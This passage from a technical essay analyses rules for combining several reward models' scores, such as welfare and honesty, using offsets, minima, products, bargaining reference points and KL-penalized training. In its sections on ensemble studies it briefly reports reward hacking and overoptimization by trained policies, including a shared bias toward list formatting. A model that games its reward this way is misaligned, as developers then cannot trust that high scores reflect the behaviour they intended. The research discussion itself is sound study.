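Adding a constant to the honesty model's scores changes neither the labels it predicts nor the gap between A and B, so using the logit as a common unit doesn't make the lowest score meaningful. When two models rank a pair of responses differently, adding a large enough constant to either model's scores makes the other model's scores the lowest for both responses, and that other model alone then determines the ranking. Since the constants can differ between prompts, the honesty model might determine the ranking on one prompt and the welfare model on the next, without anyone having chosen this.

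Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, draw the same conclusion for groups of reward models trained on the same data. If the models settle on different constants, they write, the minimum and the median are "meaningless". Their remedy adds a small penalty to the training loss,

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2\big],$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The penalty is zero when the two scores add up to zero. A flexible network can achieve this by shifting both scores equally, which doesn't affect its predicted preferences. The zero point for each prompt is then halfway between the two labeled responses.

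Taking the lowest score makes sense if every model learns from the same pairs and estimates the same thing. It doesn't settle the choice between welfare and honesty, because the zero point of the scores depends on which pair the annotators happened to see. Response C, the blunt letter, scores 1 on welfare and 3.2 on honesty.

| Labeled pair that sets the zero | A's welfare and honesty | B's welfare and honesty | Higher minimum |
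|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5, −0.4 | −0.5, 0.4 | A |
| A and C | 1.5, −0.6 | 0.5, 0.2 | B |

In the first row, each response's minimum is half of what it loses to the other on its weaker principle. The minimum rule and the equal-weight sum therefore both pick the response with the smaller loss. Centering the scores means that the minimum rule also requires comparable units.

Reward models trained on judgements of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, have no such free constant. Eisenstein and colleagues note that developers can combine these models without an adjustment. This is right if the models all judge factuality, but if one judges honesty and another welfare, it remains open whether a response that half of the annotators approve on honesty is as bad as one that half approve on welfare.

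### Several estimates of one thing, or scores for different things

The members of an ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so a developer who shifts their scores to a common level isn't taking a moral position. Failing to align the scores also does limited damage. If one model's scores for a prompt are far below the others', the minimum is always that model's score. The developer loses the protection of the other models but still ranks responses by an estimate of the right quantity.

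The same accident with a welfare model and an honesty model removes one principle from the decision. These models also have no common quantity to align their scores to. In their later survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers compare scores without level comparability to disconnected contour maps, each showing only which way is up. When levels are comparable, the maps are connected. D'Aspremont and Gevers say that an "ethical observer" supplies this connection, so it doesn't come from the maps themselves.

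People do make judgements of this kind. An editor who says that a letter is kind enough but not honest enough has compared a level of kindness with a level of honesty without using numbers. A developer could try to build on such judgements by setting each model's score to zero at the point where a response becomes wrong under that model's principle. But this treats a barely wrong lie and barely wrong neglect of someone's welfare as equally bad. A person who thinks that any lie is worse than any discomfort would reject that, and so would a utilitarian who sees nothing wrong with a harmless lie. The developer is undecided between these people's views, and so can't use either principle to set the common level without prejudging the question.

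Such an alignment can easily enter as a technical assumption, as it does in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies a family of averages that runs from the minimum to the ordinary mean, and looks for a small set of policies that does well across the whole family. It assumes that every stakeholder's reward lies between the same two positive bounds. But a shared range doesn't guarantee that the same score means the same level on each scale. Welfare and honesty scores could both run from 1 to 5 even if a 2 were a serious fault on one scale and a trivial one on the other.

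### Tests with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the minimum as a defence against reward hacking. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a substitute for human judgement to label pairs of responses. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, and optimized a policy against each ensemble's lowest score. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

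With best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, as scored by the large model. With noisy labels, heavy selection on the ensemble's mean eventually made responses worse, while selection on the minimum didn't. But the final difference was small. The minimum won 58.3% of comparisons against policies based on single reward models, and the mean won 57.8%. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the minimum prevented reward hacking when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and lost performance.

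Coste and colleagues describe no step for aligning the five models' levels. Since the models had the same data, target and pretrained starting point, their levels may have stayed close, but the loss didn't require it.

Eisenstein and colleagues did align the levels, using their penalty, and found that the minimum performed worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. It slightly beat the mean only with smaller reward models on a Reddit summarization task. The results are therefore less favorable to the minimum in the study that handled levels more carefully, but the two studies also differ in their labels, models and tasks, so the alignment may not be the reason.

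Their work also shows that alignment can't remove errors the models share. When a policy was trained on an ensemble's mean helpfulness score, roughly half of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. The ensemble's members shared a bias toward lists. If all five models overrate a response, the lowest score is also too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) still cites such shared failures as a reason ensembles can't eliminate reward hacking. Ensembles now need fewer resources, however, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions recent work in which the members are small add-ons to a network instead of full copies.

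### Tests with groups of people

Groups with conflicting preferences are closer to the moral case. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts annotators into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their labels, then retrains each model on its own group. At each step of policy training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that average. The algorithm therefore raises a minimum of averages, which can differ from an average of minima. The section on training covers this difference.

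In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two groups with different tastes, and the sorting was fully correct after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained policies with the original 7-billion-parameter model on 50 prompts. On one dataset, the max-min policy won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. A policy trained on one reward model won 55.1% and 45.1% when the first group had ten annotators for every one in the second, and 56% and 52% when the groups were the same size.

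The sorting uses only score differences, so offsets can't affect it. But the choice of the worst-off group compares average scores directly, and the algorithm doesn't align them. If one group's reward model scored everything 10 points lower, every update could go to that group. The good results for both groups suggest that nothing so extreme happened here. However, every baseline in these comparisons uses a single reward model, and none averages the two groups' models, so the gain might come from having two models rather than from taking the minimum.

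Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compare the minimum with the average. They trained the small model Gemma-2B-it to predict how people answer survey questions, treating each country as a group. A country's reward measures how closely the model's prediction matches the answers expected from that country. The reward levels are comparable in that every country's reward comes from the same formula. With cosine similarity, for example, a score of 1 means that the predicted shares of each answer match perfectly.

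When Srewa and colleagues trained on this reward, the choice of rule made almost no difference. The minimum, the average, the maximum and an adaptive rule that favors poorly served countries all ended with an average distance of 0.05 between prediction and target, and 0.06 for the worst-served country. They acknowledge that the survey may make agreement between groups relatively easy. Two other rewards are distances, so lower values are better, and the minimum as printed would pick the best-served country unless the sign is reversed in training.

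The rules differed more when the model had to rank the answer options and earned points for each one in the right place. Training on the minimum gave an average score of 0.53 and a worst-country score of 0.44. Training on the average gave 0.58 and 0.47, so the minimum did slightly worse even for the worst-served country. Part of the reason may be that training took the lowest reward on each question, while the evaluation took the lowest country average. A country can have the lowest score on many questions without having the lowest average. *APPA* (2026), which evaluates groups in a similar way, states that it takes the minimum over group averages, not individual questions.

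The common formula works because countries are groups of the same kind answering the same questions. A welfare principle and an honesty principle would need a single formula that measures how well a response satisfies either one, and choosing that formula would already determine how much honesty is as good as a given amount of welfare.

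## When is the product of reward scores meaningful?

Reward models don't need a common unit for the product of their scores to be meaningful, but a score of zero from each model has to mean that the response has none of the quality being measured. Similarly, if one person measures the widths of some rectangles in inches and another measures their heights in centimetres, the products of the two numbers still rank the rectangles correctly by area, though the sums don't. But if the second ruler is missing its first 10 centimetres, every height reads 10 too high, and even the products can give the wrong ranking.

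### Which changes of scale the product survives

Give each model its own positive multiplier $a_i$. The product for a response $y$ becomes

$$\prod_i a_i\,r_i(y)=\Big(\prod_i a_i\Big)\prod_i r_i(y).$$

Multiplying each model's scores by a positive constant $a_i$ multiplies every response's product by the same positive factor, so it can't change which response has the higher product. For positive scores, the logarithm of the product is the sum of the log scores. The rescaling adds the constant $\log a_i$ to each of model $i$'s log scores, and these constants cancel when we compare the sums for two responses.

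An offset doesn't factor out. If we add $b$ to the honesty scores, A's product is $4(2+b)=8+4b$ and B's is $3(2.8+b)=8.4+3b$, so A's is larger when $b$ exceeds 0.4.

| Change to the scores | Product for A | Product for B | Higher product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8.4 | B |
| Triple honesty | 24 | 25.2 | B |
| Triple honesty and divide welfare by 10 | 2.4 | 2.52 | B |
| Add 10 to honesty | 48 | 38.4 | A |
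| Subtract 1 from welfare | 6 | 5.6 | A |
| Square every welfare score | 32 | 25.2 | A |

The offset matters because ranking by product depends on the ratios between scores. Adding 10 to the honesty scores shrinks B's lead on honesty from 40% to 7%, which no longer makes up for a welfare score that is 25% lower. Preference labels don't determine this offset for any prompt, so a product of raw Bradley-Terry scores isn't meaningful.

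Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, want an agent to be fair to several users, such as a delivery company's customers in different places. A policy worth 10 to one user and 0 to another has a higher total than one worth 4 to each, but its product is 0 instead of 16. They also see a practical advantage in the product, because its ranking of policies doesn't depend on the rewards' units and developers don't have to tune their relative scales. This advantage holds for deliveries because zero deliveries means the same thing everywhere, whereas a score of zero from a preference-trained honesty model has no such fixed meaning.

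### Why the scores have to be positive

Suppose a cruel and dishonest letter scores −4 on welfare and −3 on honesty. Its product is 12, so it ranks above both A and B, although both models score it lowest. If only one score is negative, raising the other lowers the product. A letter that scores 4 on welfare and −1 on honesty has a product of −4, which falls to −5 if its welfare score rises to 5.

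Negative scores are common in practice. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty centers each labeled pair's scores on zero. If A and B are the labeled pair, A gets 0.5 and −0.4 from the two reward models and B gets −0.5 and 0.4, so both products are −0.2. With two reward models, this centering always makes the labeled pair tie, because one response's scores are the other's with both signs reversed.

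Exponentiating the scores would make them all positive, but their product would then rank responses exactly as the sum of the raw scores does, because $e^{r_1}\times e^{r_2}=e^{r_1+r_2}$. The developer would again need the raw scores to be in comparable units.

Another option is to shift the scores. *Grounding the Score* (2026) does this for a model that scores solutions to visual problems step by step. It turns each step's reward $R$ into $(R+1)/2$ plus a small constant, then takes the geometric mean of the $n$ results (the $n$-th root of their product). This did best or nearly best of five ways to combine the step scores when choosing among eight solutions. The shift puts the zero at a reward of −1. The small constant keeps one failed step from making the whole solution's score zero, and its size determines how much such a step lowers the score. These rewards all come from one model that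 judges one kind of thing. With a welfare model and an honesty model, the developer would have to choose two zeros, and adding half a point to the honesty scores would put A ahead of B, by 10 to 9.9.

### What ratio scales allow

Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, worked out which rules are possible when each person, or here each reward model, has a separate ratio scale, so that only the units are arbitrary. They considered rankings of all possible lists of scores, which fits rules that score each response in isolation. The ranking must stay the same when each model's scores are multiplied by a separate positive constant. It must also be continuous, so that a small enough change in the scores never reverses a strict preference. Which rules meet these requirements depends on which scores can occur and which version of the Pareto condition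 is used.

| Possible scores | With weak Pareto | With strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | Weighted products, some exponents possibly zero | Weighted products, all exponents positive |
| Positive or zero | Weighted products, some exponents possibly zero | No rule |
| All real numbers | Dictatorship of one model | No rule |

A weighted product has the form $\prod_i r_i^{w_i}$, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. If scores can be zero, this rule can violate strong Pareto, because two responses that both score 0 on honesty tie at 0 even if one is much better on welfare.

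For positive scores, only weighted products remain, because the rule has to trade one principle against another at a fixed rate in percentages. Multiplying each score by its own positive constant can move a response's scores to any other positive values, and the ranking must stay the same when this happens. So if giving up 25% of the welfare score for 40% more honesty is worthwhile at one level of the scores, it must be worthwhile at every level. The sum also fixes the rate of exchange, but in points.

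The proof for all real numbers was long and difficult until *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gave a shorter one. With two models, the main step of the shorter proof compares pairs of welfare and honesty scores with (0, 0). Multiplying a score by a positive number preserves its sign and leaves zero unchanged. All pairs with positive welfare and negative honesty must therefore compare with (0, 0) in the same way, because rescaling turns any of them into any other. They can't all tie with (0, 0), since some beat others on both scores. The same is true of pairs with negative welfare and positive honesty. Suppose both kinds are worse than (0, 0).

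1. The pair (0, −1) is then worse than (0, 0) too, because (1, −0.5) beats it on both scores and is itself worse than (0, 0). The same argument covers every pair with one zero and one negative score.
2. By continuity, (0, −1) is also worse than pairs very close to (0, 0), such as $(-\delta, 0)$ for some small $\delta$.
3. Likewise, $(-\delta, 0)$ is worse than $(0, -\varepsilon)$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
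4. Multiplying the honesty scores in step 2 by $\varepsilon$ makes $(0,-\varepsilon)$ worse than $(-\delta,0)$, which contradicts step 3.

A mirror-image argument shows that the two kinds can't both be better than (0, 0) either. One kind must therefore be better and the other worse, so the sign of one model's score determines how a response compares with (0, 0). Nebel then shows that the same model determines every other comparison.

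Continuity is essential here. Without it, a rule could sort responses by the signs of their scores, with welfare's sign taking priority, and still use the product to rank responses whose scores are all positive. But then a tiny increase in welfare, from just below zero to just above, could outweigh any amount of honesty.

Measurement theory also leads to products. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, describes Duncan Luce's 1959 principle that changing the units of the inputs may change only the unit of the output. If the inputs have independent ratio scales and the output also has a ratio scale, the formula must be a product of separate functions of the inputs, each satisfying $f(xy) = f(x)f(y)$. Powers such as $r_i^{w_i}$ are the standard example.

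A developer may also have different types of scores, such as a count of broken promises and a score learned from preferences. Anna Khmelnitskaya used Weymark and Tsui's result to prove an impossibility theorem for such mixtures. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* argues that the theorem doesn't rule out combining these scores, but leaves open which of the many remaining methods are plausible.

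Ratio scales would make moral hedging easier in one respect, because a developer could use credences as the exponents without first deciding how many points of welfare a point of honesty is worth. In the letter example, A wins when credence in welfare is above about 54%, whatever the units. The developer still sets an exchange rate by choosing the zeros, whereas a sum gets it from the units. With equal exponents and small changes to response A, a point of honesty is worth $4/2=2$ points of welfare. Adding 10 to the honesty scores reduces that to $4/12$, or a third of a point.

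Rankings alone can still provide a rough guarantee if the true scores are never negative. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) studies voting rules that use only each person's ranking of $m$ options to set the probability of choosing each option. The best such rule always comes within a factor of order $\log m$ of the highest possible geometric mean of people's expected utilities. For the sum, the best factor is of order $\sqrt m$, and that result requires normalizing each person's utilities first.

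### Multiplying gains over a reference response

A developer can create a zero by choosing a reference response $y_0$ to the same prompt and multiplying the gains over it:

$$\prod_i \big(r_i(y)-r_i(y_0)\big)^{p_i}.$$

If we replace each $r_i$ by $a_i r_i+b_i$, subtracting the reference score cancels $b_i$, and $a_i$ scales every response's product equally. The ranking therefore stays the same when we shift or rescale each model's scores separately, including shifts by the prompt offset. This formula comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, where the reference is the "disagreement point", the outcome if the parties fail to agree.

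Arrow's theorem rules out such a result for rules that satisfy independence. The theorem doesn't apply to the product of gains, because the choice between A and B now depends on the scores of a third response. The developer's choice of that third response can matter a great deal. Suppose a curt, evasive note scores 1 on both welfare and honesty, and a stock get-well message scores 2 on welfare and 1 on honesty.

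| Reference response | A's gains | B's gains | Product for A | Product for B | Higher product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt note (1, 1) | 3, 1 | 2, 1.8 | 3 | 3.6 | B |
| Get-well message (2, 1) | 2, 1 | 1, 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 | A |
| Response C, the blunt letter (1, 3.2) | 3, −1.2 | 2, −0.4 | Not valid | Not valid | None |

The formula works only when every gain over the reference is positive. The blunt letter can't serve as the reference because it is more honest than both A and B, so both would have a negative gain in honesty.

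Traffic engineers have applied this idea to the price of anarchy, which compares the outcome of people's selfish choices with the best possible outcome. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, observe that adding the same unavoidable stretch of road to every route changes the usual ratio, even though nobody drives differently. They therefore measure each traveler's saving relative to the cost at which they would stay at home. If travelers' costs have unrelated zeros and units, only weighted products of these savings satisfy the conditions they adopt. One of these conditions is Roberts's weaker form of independence, which lets a comparison depend on one fixed reference point.

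If the units are comparable, a whole family of rules becomes available, and it includes the sum, the product and the minimum of the savings. Subtracting the reference has removed the offsets, so the only remaining freedom is a common multiplier, which none of the three rankings depends on. The letters show the difference between the two cases, with gains over the curt note:

| Gains over the curt note | Sum, A and B | Product, A and B | Minimum, A and B |
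|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 4 and 3.8 | 3 and 3.6 | 1 and 1.8 |
| Honesty tripled | 6 and 7.4 | 9 and 10.8 | 3 and 2 |

Tripling honesty alone reverses the verdicts of the sum and the minimum, while the product still favors B.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give a similar example with two players. Tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change how either of them plays, but it changes the ratio of the best total to the total they reach from 6/4 to 13/8. The corresponding ratio of products stays at 9/4. They assume that every outcome is better for each player than getting nothing, which is natural when players share out resources. Travelers' savings are also positive, because anyone who would lose by traveling stays at home. But nothing ensures that a response is better than the reference on every moral principle, and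 it is most likely to be worse on one of them when the prompt makes the principles conflict.

### Where the reference point comes from

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as bargainers and use credences as the exponents. One advantage is that splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its credence changes nothing, since $x^{\alpha}x^{\beta}=x^{\alpha+\beta}$. But the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several reference points, including doing nothing and a point that combines the worst available result for each theory.

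The second of these can let a hopeless option affect the choice. In one of their examples, Abdullah has to choose between grant applications and is unsure whether animals count morally.

| Grant | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
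| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiment, the worst available values are 10 and 0. With equal credences, the product favors eradicating the disease, which gains 5 and 9. Including the rat experiment lowers the first reference value to −50. Cash now has a product of $60\times10=600$ and eradication has $65\times9=585$, so cash wins. To prevent this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst values only from options that no other option beats on every theory. A developer who measures gains from the lowest scores in a batch of sampled responses would face the same problem, since one terrible sample could change which good one wins.

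They also prove a result for two options that the theories rank in opposite ways. If the reference combines each theory's lower value, the product of average gains is highest when a policy picks each option with a probability equal to the credence in the theory that prefers it. With 70% credence in welfare, a policy would write letter A 70% of the time, whether B's honesty lead is 0.8 points or 80.

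That is a large drawback to accept in exchange for not needing comparable units. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The donation matters far more on one of her moral theories, and the killing matters far more on the other. If she has equal credence in both theories and decides each question separately, she flips a coin both times. If she decides them together, she lets two die and gives to reducing extinction risk, so she follows each theory on the question where, according to that theory, more is at stake. A developer who applies the rule one prompt at a time is like Jenny deciding each question separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a serious problem that the result depends on how decisions are grouped, and tentatively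 prefer a version of credence-weighted averaging.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, see the same insensitivity to units as a strength. It means that a theory can't dominate a decision merely because it assigns astronomical value to something, such as saving a soul. For charitable giving, they propose a reference point where each theory directs a share of the money equal to one's credence in it. Suppose one theory favors funding more births and another favors preventing them. With equal credences, their donations would cancel out, so both theories rate giving all the money to malaria nets as better. Multiplying one theory's values by ten doesn't change this result. Because the credences already determine the reference point, the gains don't need them as exponents in the product.

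A letter has no budget to divide, but a policy can divide probability among letters. The corresponding reference is a lottery, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider, that picks each principle's favorite response with a probability equal to the credence in that principle. Welfare favors A and honesty favors C, so with equal credences the lottery's average scores are 2.5 on welfare and 2.6 on honesty. Only B improves on both, so B wins, and it still wins if the zero and unit of each score are changed separately. With 70% credence in welfare, the averages are 3.1 and 2.36, and no single letter improves on both. The developer could still randomize between A and B, but would have to average each principle's scores before multiplying them.

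### Multiplying the chances of beating a reference

Wang and colleagues multiply probabilities, which are always positive and have a natural zero. They begin by asking what training should achieve, and call a response "good" if it would win a comparison with a chosen reference response. An ideal policy would produce only good responses, and otherwise keep the proportions of the initial policy $\pi_0$. To allow milder versions of this goal, they aim for

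$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ on any reward $u$ leads, if it fully succeeds, to a policy proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$. The two expressions match when $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y_0))$, so

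$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big).$$

With several reward models, Wang and colleagues want responses that are good on every property. They assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each property is independent of the others. The probability of being good on all of them is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the training reward is its logarithm:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i(x,y_{0,i})\big),$$

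where each model can have its own reference response $y_{0,i}$.

This corrects the sum's result in their example, where a response with a 90% chance of winning on each property tied with one whose chances were 45% and 99%. The products of these chances are 0.81 and about 0.45, so with $\beta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, the first response becomes about 1.8 times as likely as the second.

The conclusion in this case doesn't depend on independence, because whatever the relation between the two judgements, the first response has an 80% to 90% chance of being good on both properties and the second has a 44% to 45% chance. In closer cases, the assumption of independence matters. If everyone who approves of a response on its weaker property also approves of it on the stronger one, the chance that it is good on both equals the lower of the two probabilities, so the minimum is the correct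 rule instead of the product.

Maximizing the chance that a response is good in both respects makes more sense for helpfulness and harmlessness, when a developer wants both, than for moral uncertainty. Someone who is hedging thinks that one principle or the other is right, and may care more about the chance that a response is good by the correct one. That chance is the average of the win probabilities, weighted by credence. With reference scores of zero and 70% credence in welfare, the average narrowly favors A, by 0.952 to 0.950, while the product favors B, by 0.898 to 0.865. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weights have no clear interpretation in their formula. They adjust the reference scores instead, since lowering the reference for one property makes training focus sooner on the others.

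### Win probabilities still depend on units

Subtracting the reference score removes the prompt offset, and the logistic function keeps every factor positive, even when a response scores below the reference. But a multiplier on the scores doesn't factor out of the logistic function. In the table, both models' reference scores are zero.

| Change to the scores | A's chance of winning on both | B's chance of winning on both | Higher chance |
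|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.865 | 0.898 | B |
| Triple honesty | 0.980 | 0.952 | A |
| Divide all scores by 10 | 0.329 | 0.327 | A |

Under the product rule, tripling the honesty scores changes the top-ranked letter from B to A, the less honest one. Before the change, A has an 88% chance of beating the reference on honesty and B has a 94% chance. Afterwards both chances are above 99%, so the ranking depends almost entirely on welfare. Under the plain sum, the top-ranked letter changes from A to B instead, because the larger gap in honesty scores has more influence on the total.

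The last row shows that a common unit isn't enough either. When all the scores are close to their references, the logarithm of the win probability is nearly linear, so the method ranks responses almost as the sum does. The method approaches the minimum when the scores are far apart, because the worst one dominates. The absolute size of the scores therefore determines whether the method behaves more like the sum or the minimum.

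A developer who trusts the Bradley-Terry noise model can reply that these changes aren't allowed, because tripling the scores changes the predicted label probabilities. On this view, the method uses exactly the information that preference training provides and needs no further comparison between the models. But the size of a logit gap also depends on how carefully the annotators worked, and a network trained on one label per pair may exaggerate the gap. If most responses already beat the honesty reference, clearer instructions for the honesty annotators could therefore make the policy less honest.

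### How the method performed

Wang and colleagues tested the product rule on helpfulness and harmlessness, with reward models of 220 million parameters and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They compared it with a weighted sum of the raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the original policy's median on both properties.

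The new method did better than the weighted sum in best-of-$n$ selection, with up to 191 candidates, and in training with PPO. Its responses also had more balanced scores. When training moved the policy far from its starting point, reward hacking made the weighted sum's results worse, and the gap grew. However, the measure of success is very close to what the method maximizes, especially in best-of-$n$ selection, where the reference scores were estimates of the same medians. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

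A test on helpfulness alone also supports the reasoning about offsets. Subtracting the reference without applying the logistic function changed nothing, as the theory predicts, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't affect the best policy. Applying the logistic function with zero as the reference on every prompt gave worse results than the raw scores. Wang and colleagues explain that a fixed reference has no meaning when each prompt has its own arbitrary offset.

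*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed threshold $\tau$ for each reward. Below the threshold, a steeper slope penalizes low scores. Above it, in the version that worked best, the reward becomes $\log(r-\tau+1)$. The sum of two such logarithms is the logarithm of a product in which each score is measured from one point below its threshold. The result therefore depends on both the zero point and the units of each score.

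In their main experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward, with a threshold of zero. A larger language model rated the result above that of a plain sum in 75% of decided comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The fixed threshold did no visible harm, perhaps because the offsets varied little between prompts. But the researchers chose the settings based on results from similar data, so the success doesn't show that a score of zero means "harmless enough".

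A more recent method, by Yuan and colleagues, also adjusts the weights during training. It gives more weight to rewards that fall short, fluctuate or stop improving, and less to those that are already high. In tests on reasoning, writing with citations and open-ended answers, it produced more balanced scores than fixed weights did. But a developer combining a welfare model with an honesty model would still have to decide when the two scores fall equally short.

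## Does training a policy demand more than ranking responses?

A policy is a probability distribution over letters, so training has to compare distributions. That comparison can depend on how much better one letter is than another, but a ranking shows only which is better.

A combination rule gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $W(x,y)$. A developer can use $W$ to pick the best of several sampled responses or to train a policy to increase the average $W$, with or without a KL penalty. Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity in a reward function harmless for a given use if every version of the function that fits the data leads to the same result. Ambiguity that doesn't change which response is picked can therefore still change the policy that training produces.

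### Picking the best of several responses

Best-of-$n$ selection needs only the order of $W$. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derive the distribution it produces. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a response from the starting policy $\pi_0$ scores lower than $y$. If no two responses tie, their formula simplifies to

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y)=\big(F(y)+\pi_0(y)\big)^n-F(y)^n.$$

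The scores enter only through $F$, which stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of $W$.

Suppose the starting policy writes letters A, B and C equally often, and the developer keeps the better of two samples. The top-ranked letter then appears with probability 5/9, the middle one with 3/9 and the last with 1/9. The minimum and the product both rank the letters B, A, C, so they produce the same behavior, even though the minimums in that order are 2.8, 2 and 1 and the products are 8.4, 8 and 3.2. Every earlier result about when a rule's ranking is meaningful therefore applies to this selection method.

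### Comparing averages

Comparing average rewards requires more than ranking responses, as a calculation with the minimum shows. If we add a letter D that scores 3.2 on both welfare and honesty, we can compare a steady policy that always writes A with a variable policy that writes C or D with equal probability.

| | Steady policy (A) | Variable policy (C or D) | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
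| Lowest score | 2 | 1 or 3.2, average 2.1 | Variable |
| Logarithm of the lowest score | 0.693 | 0 or 1.163, average 0.582 | Steady |

Level comparability allows taking the logarithm of every score. Doing so leaves the minimum's ranking of the letters unchanged but reverses the ranking of the two policies, so comparable levels are not enough to rank policies by their expected lowest score.

A common affine scale solves this problem. If every score $r_i$ becomes $a\,r_i+b$, with the same positive $a$ and the same $b$ for both models, each policy's expected minimum also becomes $a$ times its old value plus $b$, so the order of the policies stays the same. No other increasing change of scale preserves the order in every case. For example, a certain score of 2 ties with an equal chance of 1 or 3, so the new value of 2 must still lie halfway between the new values of 1 and 3, and the only increasing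 functions that preserve every such midpoint are straight lines.

The sum and product rules need no extra information for training a policy. Under unit comparability, the admissible changes multiply the sum by a positive number and add a constant. Under separate ratio scales, they multiply the product by a positive number. Neither change affects which policy has the higher average.

A perfect optimizer working on one prompt needs only a ranking. If it can write any letter, it gets the highest average reward by writing D, the top-ranked letter, every time. But Skalse and colleagues point out that real algorithms may not find the best policy, so it is prudent to preserve the order of all policies and not just which one is best. A network may also be unable to write D reliably. If the style that sometimes produces D also sometimes produces C, using it is a gamble, and the developer can't tell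 from rankings without error rates whether that gamble is worth taking.

### Combining before or after averaging

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways to apply a rule to a policy: averaging the combined scores and combining the average scores. The results are equal for a weighted sum, but with the minimum they can favor different policies.

Suppose a policy writes A half the time and C half the time. A's lowest score is 2 and C's is 1, so the policy's average minimum is 1.5, which is worse than the 2 it would get by always writing A. But its average scores are 2.5 on welfare and 2.6 on honesty, so the minimum of its averages is 2.5, which is better than the 2 from always writing A. The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues uses the minimum of the averages, since it raises the lowest group average.

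Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the combined scores when the result of a single run matters most, and combining the averages when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate. A person who asks for one letter does not benefit from the honesty of a letter that someone else received, which favors averaging the combined scores. Combining the averages makes more sense if the reward models represent groups of users who each use the system many times.

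Combining the averages doesn't reduce the information required. The minimum of averages also requires more than comparable levels, because taking the logarithm of every score turns the mixture's lead over A into an exact tie. It requires a special algorithm too, because it can't be expressed as a score for each response.

### What the KL penalty adds

As noted for the product rule, the best policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{W(x,y)/\beta}$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of this expression over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt $x$, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

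When training a policy, the size of the gap between two responses' rewards affects the result even on a single prompt with a perfect optimizer. Wang and colleagues consider two responses with a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating a reference. With $\beta=1$, training on the raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the logarithm of the win probability multiplies it by about 1.01.

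Adding a constant to $W$ does not change the policy, because $Z(x)$ absorbs it. Multiplying $W$ by $a$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$, because $\beta$ sets how many points of $W$ are needed to justify an additional unit of KL divergence. A sum under unit comparability therefore gives the same policy after a change of unit only if the developer readjusts $\beta$. If A and B start out equally likely and $\beta=1$, A's lead of 0.2 in the sum makes it 1.22 times as likely as B. Tripling both models' scores raises this ratio to 1.82, and tripling $\beta$ as well returns it to 1.22.

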